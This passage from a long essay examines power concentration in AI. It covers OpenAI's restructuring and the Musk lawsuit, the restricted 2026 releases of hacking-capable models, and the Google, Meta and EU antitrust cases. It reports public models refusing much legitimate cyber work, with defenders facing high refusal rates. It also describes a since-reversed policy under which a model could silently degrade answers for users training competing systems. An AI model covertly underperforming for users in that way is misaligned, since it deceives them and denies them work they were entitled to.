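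OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would also be a large shareholder, giving it more resources for its charitable work. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion in early 2026, and Microsoft's about $135 billion.

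The nonprofit gained a valuable shareholding but lost its claim to everything above the investors' cap. It could still appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain had objected that the revised plan, unlike the old structure, would not by default create a legal obligation to put the charitable mission above everything else. The attorneys general can still supervise the nonprofit. But a nonprofit board that wanted to overrule the company would still have to deal with the employees and investors who prevailed in 2023.

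### What Musk alleged and what the jury decided

In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving about $38 million to a charity that they then turned into a business. He wanted the court to undo the conversion, remove both men and award the nonprofit more than $130 billion. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that donors generally cannot sue when a charity changes course. They can sue for fraud, but they must show that someone lied to them when they donated. Musk therefore needed evidence of what the founders had intended in 2017.

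In September 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and wondered what would take him personally to $1 billion. In November he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit "three months later", then "it was a lie".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes these fragments alongside longer passages. According to OpenAI, Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave. In its account, Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not make that promise, and he never made it. Brockman testified in court that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

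The longer passage makes the line about a lie look better for Brockman, since refusing to make a false promise is honest. It helps him less with another line from the same entry, where he wrote that if they converted without Musk, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff already knew what the two men preferred.

When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she refused OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial, and The Republic quoted her as saying that part of it depended on whether jurors believed the witnesses. When the trial began in April, only the claims of breach of charitable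 trust and unjust enrichment remained, Fortune (2026) reported. The case no longer included the fraud claims, which depended most directly on intent.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, reports that the jurors had to stop there under the verdict form's instructions. They never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not prove that the founders acted in good faith. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival.

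The dispute was still going on in late 2026. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but according to Mondaq, the judge had not yet granted it and he had filed no notice of appeal. In a second phase of the same case, Musk and his AI company xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive deals for technology and compute, and by restricting investors from backing competitors. The judge doubts these claims because she sees "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has counterclaims, and in July the court appointed a mediator. In a separate Texas case, Musk's companies allege that OpenAI and Apple protected each other's positions in chatbots and smartphones. Apple has settled, and a jury trial against OpenAI is due to begin on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

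### A plan, or one answer after another

One can read this history as a plan to escape control, in which the other founders got rid of Musk, then the directors who had fired Altman lost their seats, and then the company tried to end the nonprofit's control. One can also read it as a series of responses to the need for capital and to better-funded rivals. On this reading, OpenAI's leaders mostly did what anyone would have had to do to keep competing.

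OpenAI did need capital, and Sutskever described that need in the summer of 2017, weeks before the argument over control. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale to compete seriously with Google. In December 2018, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Musk later sued over the for-profit arm, but he had earlier tried to set one up himself, which makes it hard to treat the arm as a plot against the nonprofit.

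But OpenAI's need for money does not explain its founders' choices about who should be in charge. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever badly needed funds, yet they rejected terms from Musk, their largest donor, over control. They wrote in an email that they were willing to give up equity and personal control, and that they wanted to prevent a dictatorship. That same month, Brockman wrote in his journal about getting away from Musk and making $1 billion. He probably meant both, and I see no reason to assume he had only one motive.

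Decisions in which seeking money and seeking control would lead to different choices would best distinguish the two readings. The plan to end the nonprofit's control is one such decision. If investors insisted on it, OpenAI was responding to its need for capital. If OpenAI's managers offered it before anyone asked, or turned down other structures that would have raised the same money, the first reading becomes much stronger. Drafts of the investment terms and notes of the negotiations could settle this. OpenAI eventually kept the nonprofit in control and still reached a valuation of almost $1 trillion, so investors were evidently willing to accept that arrangement. This is only weak evidence of what they demanded in 2024, because after the events of 2023 they may have thought that the nonprofit's control mattered little in practice.

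A long-running plan would also need people who kept to it. Musk left in 2018, and Sutskever voted to fire Altman in 2023. Altman and Brockman stayed throughout, so the plan would have to be theirs, and the 2017 papers contain much more about Brockman's thinking than about Altman's. Opportunism fits the public record at least as well. Someone who wanted to run OpenAI and took each chance to keep running it would have left much the same record without planning in 2017 for what happened in 2025.

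Internal documents are good evidence of what people knew and when. The September email proves that its recipients had read a warning about one person controlling AGI. A private journal is better evidence of motive than an email meant to persuade somebody, especially where the writer admits something that discredits him. But Brockman's journal records one man's thoughts, which changed from day to day. Musk's lawyers took the words "we truly want the b-corp" from notes in which Sutskever also says that his preferences are not set in stone and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Neither man's notes from 2017 can establish why Altman or a different board made a decision eight years later.

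Each side also chose which passages to publish, and some of the emails have whole paragraphs blacked out. One reader who commented on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* suspected that people discuss power by telephone to avoid leaving a record, though another thought this was overstated. If the first reader is right even some of the time, the absence of a written plan is only weak evidence that there was no plan.

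### The four questions

In 2017 Musk openly sought control of OpenAI, though he said it would be temporary. Altman wanted to lead OpenAI, and OpenAI wanted to lead the field, but nothing made public so far shows that Altman or anyone else there sought control over society at large.

The founders foresaw the danger more clearly than almost anyone in a comparable position. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". They knew what success would mean without knowing that OpenAI would succeed, and the Law Commission's definition covers this kind of conditional foresight.

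Without OpenAI, some other company would very probably have led the field, since Google had more money, more chips and DeepMind. But a nonprofit might not have controlled that company, and the race might have started later. Inside OpenAI, Altman proved very hard to replace in 2023, though mainly because the staff and Microsoft wanted him back.

Deliberate entrenchment is the least certain of the four. The 2019 structure gave the board more power over investors than most companies' boards have. The clearest attempt to make OpenAI's leadership harder to overrule was the plan to end the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI dropped after critics objected and the attorneys general intervened. The plan's stated purpose was to raise capital, and the documents that could show whether it had another purpose are not public.

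## Restricted release of the strongest models in 2026

In 2026, three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, restricted access to some of their best models' capabilities, ten years after Sutskever suggested that OpenAI could stop sharing its science. They said the models were good enough at hacking to be dangerous if misused, and they let organisations they chose use them first. This can concentrate power even if nobody wants it to, because the developers decide which organisations get ahead of the rest.

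### What the developers held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public (Willison 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic attributes this to the model's general skill with code, since a model that can modify complex software can also find its weak points. The restriction therefore kept a better general-purpose model from everyone else, including people with no interest in hacking.

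On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' software could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The US government suspended all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, under an export control directive. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

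OpenAI held back less, releasing GPT-6 Astra to the public but limiting its cyber functions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company rated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attack works (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

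Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind Program, which it had launched four weeks earlier for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. About two weeks later it opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

The table shows the situation in mid-November and is based on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) and The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

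| Developer | Restricted version | Who can use it | What the public can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists who pass its checks | Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | At first, a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for the most advanced work | Astra, which refuses advanced hacking requests |
| Google | Argon with specialised cyber capabilities | Vetted Fairwind partners | Argon with guardrails, for developers and subscribers |

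### How a safety measure makes a gatekeeper

A request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. A week later, Fable 5 avoided the problem by blocking cyber work that could help either an owner or a thief.

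A developer that cannot reliably tell harmful requests from legitimate ones has to restrict who can use the model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants, a ban on sharing or reselling access, and a rule that only an organisation's own security teams may use the specialised model. Organisations that are admitted can repair their systems early and learn to work with the model, while the rest face the same attackers with weaker tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models in August. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by June, when it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

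Restricted release also gives the developer a head start. Google planned to give its internal teams and selected defenders a version of Argon without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Before the announcement, Google had used Argon to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across its data centres. Any company can use its own unreleased model, but restricting release prolongs the time when few others can. This is a mild form of what Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access.

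The gap between public and restricted access was widest in April, when outsiders had no version of Mythos. By November, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model, and Anthropic's published scores differed only where the safeguards took effect. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The difference matters far more in cybersecurity and some areas of biology, where Fable refuses much of the work.

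Anthropic has also tried sharing the model's results without giving access to the model itself. In August it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers cannot ask the model to write an attack. The arrangement protects many more organisations at little risk, but it also makes them more dependent on Anthropic, because they can use the model only in the ways Anthropic provides.

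### Konwinski's objection

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, published the fullest criticism that summer in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that centralising access can therefore seem reasonable. But he argues that people concerned with safety have asked how to keep bad actors out and have rarely examined how centralising access affects everyone else. He compares AI to railways and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who could accumulate power. If a few private companies decide who may work with the best models and which research they may do, he calls the result a "permissioned frontier".

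He thinks the people who lead the laboratories are mostly thoughtful, and he does not accuse anyone of planning this. He thinks the drift comes from the incentives of a few organisations and from decisions that were "many rational, most well-intentioned, and all compounding". But he says that good intentions are "not a governance system". Brockman and Sutskever made a similar point to Musk in 2017.

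Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic reversed course. He thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He also argues that secrecy harms safety, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

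Konwinski combines two barriers that need different remedies. The first is cost, because a new frontier model takes billions of dollars to train and universities can't get the computing power. Unrestricted access to Mythos would not change that. The second is permission, which a developer could grant at any time. The restricted releases of 2026 are evidence only of the second barrier, which has applied mainly to cybersecurity and biology since the public versions appeared.

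His remedy is a research commons with public and philanthropic funding, large amounts of compute and access to state-of-the-art models, where leading scientists could work without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that it would not match the biggest companies' budgets. It would also be a gatekeeper, because it would have to decide who could do dangerous work there, but it would have no product to protect.

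### The danger of wide release

Konwinski's favourite precedent is the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee chose to keep its foundations open. That is a good precedent for infrastructure, but a weaker one for a model that can break into it. Just Security reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had already used an earlier Anthropic product against about 30 organisations, though they succeeded in only a handful of cases. It also reports that Britain's AI safety institute independently judged Mythos a "step up" in cyber capability over other frontier models. If Anthropic had released Mythos without safeguards in April, the next such group would have had a much better tool while most of the flaws it could find were still unpatched.

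By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and fixing them. A head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before attackers catch up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

Under the same forecast, the case for restriction weakens over time. The Vanguard USA, relaying a TechCrunch report, writes that some security researchers already feel at a disadvantage under OpenAI's limits, because attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the guardrails removed. The limits still gain time if those models are far behind, but they mostly hold back people who obey them if the models are nearly as good. The value of the limits therefore depends more on how far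 open models lag than on either side's principles.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a middle course of sharing powerful capabilities with several independent bodies so that no small group has them alone. The defenders' programmes do part of this. By September, Google's had more than 650 participants, including government agencies (Flynn 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). But these participants get access so that they can protect their own systems, and they can't easily act as a check on a developer that chose them and can remove them. A body meant to do that would need access the developer could not withdraw at will, and permission to use it to examine the developer's conduct. Each such body would also be another place from which a dangerous model could leak, so it is probably better to have several than several hundred.

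### Whether foresight should count as intent

The companies intended to create a gap between defenders and attackers. They could put defenders ahead only by keeping the capability from most people, so the exclusion was a means to their end. In legal terms, the gap between chosen defenders and other legitimate defenders is a foreseen side effect. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, so it knew about this problem and accepted it.

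Konwinski fears a third result, in which a few companies permanently decide who may do frontier research. Nobody could have called that practically certain in April, because it depends on how long the restrictions last and how many developers stay at the frontier. The right comparison for this result is recklessness, so judging it depends largely on whether the risk was justified.

We can tell a side effect from an aim by asking whether the company would count its plan a failure if the effect did not occur. If a perfect safeguard appeared tomorrow and every honest user could have Mythos, Anthropic's stated plan would have succeeded, whereas a company that wanted to be the gatekeeper would have lost something. So a company can foresee that its plan will exclude people without trying to gain control, just as a pharmacist can when locking up morphine.

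A company that knows its restrictions shut out honest users should still take responsibility for the effect. It owes those users an explanation, a way to apply for access, and an effort to reduce the harm. The restrictions are excusable only while the danger is real and there is no less harmful way to avoid it.

### Signs of a pretext

If the safety reason were a pretext, the restrictions might outlast the danger. So far the companies have mostly loosened them. Anthropic released a public model of the Mythos class after about nine weeks, and Google opened Argon after two. The price of Anthropic's restricted model also fell, from $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) in April to $8 in November, which one would not expect from a company exploiting a captive market. But the vetting has become a standing arrangement, and Anthropic's programme for security teams now covers "future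 models" as well as current ones. A better test will come when a freely downloadable model matches Mythos Preview at hacking, because making people apply for access to that level of ability would then do little for safety.

Companies could also favour their partners when choosing who gets access. Anthropic sells the model through the cloud services of three of its launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But these companies also run software that billions of people rely on, so they would belong on a list drawn up without favouritism, and Google is one of Anthropic's main competitors. Google's preference for its own customers is easier to see. Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and Google refers those that are not yet customers to a separate page. That may only be a convenient way to check identities, but it also gives a hospital that uses another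 cloud a reason to switch. OpenAI has a financial interest as well, since it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, Fortune (2026) reported. A list of the applicants each company turned down, with reasons, would be much better evidence of favouritism than these business interests.

Refusing outside review would be the most damaging sign, but developers have mostly accepted it. The British institute examined Mythos, OpenAI used external testers, and Google says it is taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. However, these reviews assess how dangerous a model is, not whether the developer chose its users fairly. The US government has had some say over access to Mythos, and Anthropic works with it on expanding Glasswing, but a government has its own reasons to prefer some users to others.

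None of this shows a pretext. The policy Konwinski criticised comes closest, because degrading the work of people who train competing systems protects a company's market position whatever else it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, revised two days after their release, mentions an "initial version" of its safeguards on frontier model development, which is probably the same policy. The word "safeguards" suggests a safety purpose, and limiting who can build powerful AI could serve one. But secrecy made the policy hard to contest, and Anthropic dropped the original approach after criticism. As in OpenAI's case, proof of motive would have to come from internal papers, and no court has opened Anthropic's.

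### The four questions

The three companies aimed to control who could use certain capabilities. Nothing they have published shows that they aimed to control the field, but a company with that aim would be unlikely to announce it.

They foresaw the immediate gap, and said so. By the summer they had also had a public warning about the lasting one.

The harm is only partly structural when judged by replaceability. Three rivals made similar choices within six months, so if Anthropic had never existed, some other developer would probably have become a gatekeeper. But any one of them could have ended the arrangement by releasing a comparable model without safeguards, though that would have given attackers the same tool.

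As for entrenchment, the companies have built permanent vetting systems but have kept approving more people. Anthropic's withdrawn policy on competing systems came closest to deliberate entrenchment, since it could have made Anthropic's lead harder for others to close.

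## Google's search monopoly and the legal line between growth and exclusion

American judges have had to separate earned dominance from deliberate exclusion since 1890, when the Sherman Act made it an offence to "monopolize" a market. A firm may come to dominate a market because customers prefer its product, but it may not keep its dominance by stopping rivals from reaching those customers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, found that Google had come to dominate internet search with a product customers preferred, and had then kept its dominance by shutting out rivals. Unlike the jury in Musk's lawsuit, he decided the substance of the dispute, after reviewing years of internal documents and testimony from Google's rivals and partners.

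### Alcoa, Grinnell and Microsoft

The Sherman Act does not define monopolising, so judges had to define it. In 1945 a federal appeals court considered Alcoa, which supplied more than 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Judge Learned Hand accepted that a firm could have a monopoly "thrust upon it", either because the market was too small for a second plant or because the firm outlasted the others through skill and hard work. He thought it would be wrong to urge firms to compete and then punish the winner. But he thought Alcoa had gone further, because nothing had forced it to keep doubling its capacity before anyone else could enter the business. Critics have objected ever since that building ahead of demand is what a good competitor does.

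Hand wrote that "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing," so the government did not have to prove that Alcoa specifically intended to shut others out. In criminal law terms, he treated a foreseen side effect the same as a purpose.

The Supreme Court gave the test its modern form in 1966, in a case against Grinnell, whose companies had 87% of the market for burglar and fire alarms monitored from a central station. The offence requires both monopoly power and the "willful acquisition or maintenance" of that power, as distinguished from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell had bought up competitors and agreed with others to divide the territory, so the court had little trouble finding that it had acquired its power willfully. The word "willful" is less helpful in harder cases, since a firm that improves its product also does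 so on purpose.

In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington set out a method for those harder cases when it ruled on Microsoft. Windows ran on more than 95% of Intel-compatible personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because programmers might write software to run on the browser instead of on Windows. Microsoft responded with contracts that kept Netscape off new computers and away from the customers of internet providers. Under the court's method, the plaintiff must first show that the conduct harmed the competitive process, not just one competitor. The defendant can then offer a justification, such as that the conduct made the product work better. The plaintiff can rebut this or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. The court judges the conduct by its effect, and uses evidence of motive only to help predict that effect.

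The same judgment contains a version of the replaceability test. Microsoft argued that nobody had proved Netscape would have become a real rival to Windows. The court replied that nobody can reconstruct a market that never existed, and that the firm whose misconduct created the uncertainty should bear it. The court required only that the conduct seem reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. But it wanted much clearer proof of causation before breaking up a company, and it threw out an order to split Microsoft in two.

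### How a lead in search grows by itself

These figures come from Mehta's August 2024 findings. They cover the United States, except for the payments, which Google made under contracts that also apply to other countries.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Google's share of general search queries, 2009 | 80% |
| The same share, 2020 | 89%, and 95% on mobile devices |
| Share of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, 2020 | About 6% |
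| Google's share of revenue from text advertisements on search pages, 2020 | 88% |
| Google's payments to partners for default placement, 2021 | $26.3 billion |
| Google's payment to Apple alone, 2022 | An estimated $20 billion |
| Share of all queries entered where those contracts made Google the default | About half |

Some of this dominance comes from data. When people search, the search engine records which results they click and how soon they come back to try another. Engineers use these records to improve the rankings, and better results attract more people, who leave more records. Extra data helps little with common queries, since even a small search engine gets thousands of searches for the weather, but it helps a lot with rare ones. In a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing. Google collects as many searches in 13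 months as Bing does in more than 17 years.

Advertisers also go where the users are, so a search engine with more users earns more and can afford better engineers. Economists say a product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user because others use it. A social network, for example, is of little use to someone whose friends are elsewhere. Search has little of this direct effect. My neighbour's choice of search engine makes no immediate difference to me, though his searches may improve my results later if we use the same one.

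A popular search engine gets these advantages without doing anything to its rivals. Google's contracts strengthened these advantages. According to the California Lawyers Association's summary of the case, Google had exclusive arrangements, some exclusive only in practice, with browser developers such as Apple and Mozilla, phone makers such as Samsung, and wireless carriers such as Verizon. Users could switch to another search engine, but most people keep the default. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, about 80% of searches go to Bing, though some of those users may prefer it. Google estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and other Apple mobile devices if Apple replaced it as the default.

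A rival without the defaults had fewer searches to learn from, which made its results worse and reduced its chance of winning the defaults. Neeva, a search company co-founded by a former head of Google's advertising business, closed its search engine in 2023 after failing to get enough users. The payments also gave Apple a strong reason not to build a competing search engine, though it was one of the few companies rich enough to do so.

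### Which part was unlawful

Mehta found that Google had hired thousands of skilled engineers, kept innovating and built the best search engine in the industry. He did not fault Google for any of this, or for the advantage it got from its users' data as such. He held that its exclusive contracts broke the law because they denied rivals the searches they needed to compete.

Google replied that it had won the contracts fairly, because Apple was free to take a better offer and never received one. But the contracts helped create the difference in quality that made Google's offer the best. If Apple had chosen on quality alone in 2022, it would very probably have chosen Google, though a rival with access to half of the country's searches for the previous ten years might have been a more serious candidate.

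Google repeated the argument in its May 2026 appeal. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google says there is no finding that its partners would have picked a rival without the agreements. Under the Microsoft judgment, Google's opponents do not have to pass this replaceability test to prove a violation. The argument also does not explain why Google paid $26.3 billion in one year if it would have had the same position anyway. Google can answer that it was paying for promotion, as many companies do, but its own estimate of what it would lose on Apple's devices suggests that the defaults moved a great many searches.

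Nobody can say how much of Google's 89% share came from growth and how much from exclusion. Its 80% share in 2009 is not a reliable measure of honest success, because Google had been paying Apple since 2005. The contracts could also have done harm without raising Google's share. If that share would otherwise have fallen to 60%, the contracts did harm by keeping it level, and a chart of market shares would not show it.

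### Remedies and the arrival of generative AI

The Justice Department and the states wanted Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and perhaps, later, its Android operating system. He refused in September 2025, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the plaintiffs had "overreached" because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restraints. He tried to limit the remedy to the illegal conduct, so Google keeps both products but has to give up some of what it gained through its exclusionary contracts.

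For six years, Google may not make exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini AI app. It can still pay to be the default, but it can't tie those payments to a commitment of more than a year or stop a partner from offering rival products. Mehta allowed the payments because he thought ending them would hurt phone makers, browser developers and consumers, in some cases cripplingly. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and user behavior data. It must sell them search results and ads while they develop their own technology.

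Of the remedies, data sharing most directly targets the feedback between users and quality. It had not started by May 2026, more than three months after the judgment took effect. MacRumors reports that the committee overseeing it had not yet decided the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify.

Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the original trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. He found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots for information they used to get from a search engine, though chatbots were not yet close to replacing search. AI made him more cautious about restricting Google, because new competitors had arrived with enormous sums of money. But it also led him to extend the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app,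 although nobody had shown that Google broke the law in AI, because he wanted to prevent dominance in search from becoming dominance in AI.

Mehta had written that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that he overrated these competitors, because none had a customer base near Google's and Google was adding AI to every product its customers used. It adds that the opinion ignored Google's cloud infrastructure. Mehta was right that the new competitors had money, given OpenAI's valuation by the following April. The critics have a stronger case on distribution, because a company that reaches most searchers by default can put its own chatbot in front of them at almost no cost.

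Mehta is "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if his remedies do not substantially restore competition, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. Rather than wait, the government asked the appeals court in July 2026 to consider such a ban, according to Perlman (2026), in *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*. Academics, advocacy groups and several of Google's rivals also want stronger remedies. They told the court that Google can still dominate both search and AI under the present ones, according to Koenig (2026), in *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*.

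Google wants the whole ruling overturned. If it loses, it wants AI companies such as OpenAI excluded from the shared data, arguing that their products did not exist during the period the case covered. In its last brief, in October, Google said the government was attacking dominance the company had earned (Koenig's *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win* (2026)). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the government sued (Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026)).

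### Meta: evidence of motive, but no monopoly

In the same month, the court will hear the Federal Trade Commission's appeal against Meta, which owns Facebook. The Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, says Meta illegally kept a monopoly in personal social networking by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

The evidence of motive against Meta was better than anything in the Google case. In 2008 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". In 2012 his finance chief asked whether the point of buying Instagram was to neutralise a potential competitor, and Zuckerberg answered that this was part of it. Within the hour he wrote again to say he hadn't meant to suggest that the purchase was meant to prevent competition.

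The Commission lost anyway in November 2025, because Judge James Boasberg found that Meta had no monopoly. The Commission had defined the market narrowly, as apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta's main competitor was Snapchat. Boasberg held that the market also included TikTok and YouTube. People had switched to them when Facebook and Instagram stopped working for several hours in 2021, and had switched to Meta's apps when TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States in January 2025. Meta's apps had also changed, and its appeal brief says friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)).

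Boasberg required proof that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one in the past. The Commission argues on appeal that he should have asked whether Meta had one in 2020, when the Commission sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Meta answers that competition from TikTok and YouTube "in the here and now" settles the matter (Koenig, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*, 2026). If judges look only at the present, a company can profit from an unlawful monopoly for ten years and escape liability because a new competitor appeared before the trial, but if they look at the past, they may break up a company that no longer dominates any market.

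On motive alone, Meta would probably have looked worse than Google. Judge Mehta condemned Google's contracts for their effect, without needing evidence of intent like Zuckerberg's email. Meta may really have planned to buy off competition, but a Chinese company it did not own then built a better feed of short videos. American monopoly law leaves most failed attempts at control alone. Attempted monopolisation is a separate offence, but it requires a dangerous probability of success.

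### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022 out of frustration with cases that lasted this long. The Act imposes duties in advance on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission enforces the Act and does not have to prove that a company became large unfairly or that its conduct harmed competition.

A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's market, run an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and have an "entrenched and durable" position. The law presumes all of this from numbers:

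- The company had turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same platform service in at least three member states.
- That service had at least 45 million monthly users and at least 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- It reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

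A company that passes the thresholds can try to show that it is not a gatekeeper, and the Commission can, after an investigation, designate a company that falls below them. The Commission designated the first six gatekeepers in September 2023: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft. Meta is therefore a gatekeeper in the EU alongside ByteDance, even though competition from TikTok helped it avoid a monopoly finding in the United States.

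Some of the duties overlap with Mehta's remedies. Gatekeepers must let users change defaults easily, and those that run search engines must share data on rankings, queries and clicks with rivals on fair terms. Gatekeepers must also get users' consent before combining personal data from different services, which limits how much a lead in one service can help them in another. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for offering users only a choice between accepting this combination of their data and paying for a subscription, according to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. The Commission can fine a company only after it breaks a duty, but the duties can apply to a company that has done nothing wrong.

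The European approach avoids arguments about motive, but it puts the same duties on a company that won every customer by being better as on one that cheated, and those duties can delay new products or make them worse. It therefore suits modest obligations, such as sharing data or offering a choice, better than a forced sale.

### What carries over to power gained through AI

The most useful idea in these cases is that a company's position can be judged separately from the acts that protect it. Mehta could say that Google deserved to lead and had also broken the law to stay ahead. The same could be true of an AI developer. If it leads because it trained a better model, it has done nothing wrong, but an exclusive contract that keeps a rival from chips, customers or data needs its own justification. The Microsoft court's rule on uncertainty also applies to AI, because it is unreasonable to demand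 proof of what competitors would have achieved when a company has deliberately blocked them.

The data loop in search applies only partly to AI chatbots. Developers learn from how people use their chatbots, but they also train models on text, code and problems that they can obtain without having many users. This helps explain how OpenAI could become a serious competitor to Google without first winning a large share of search.

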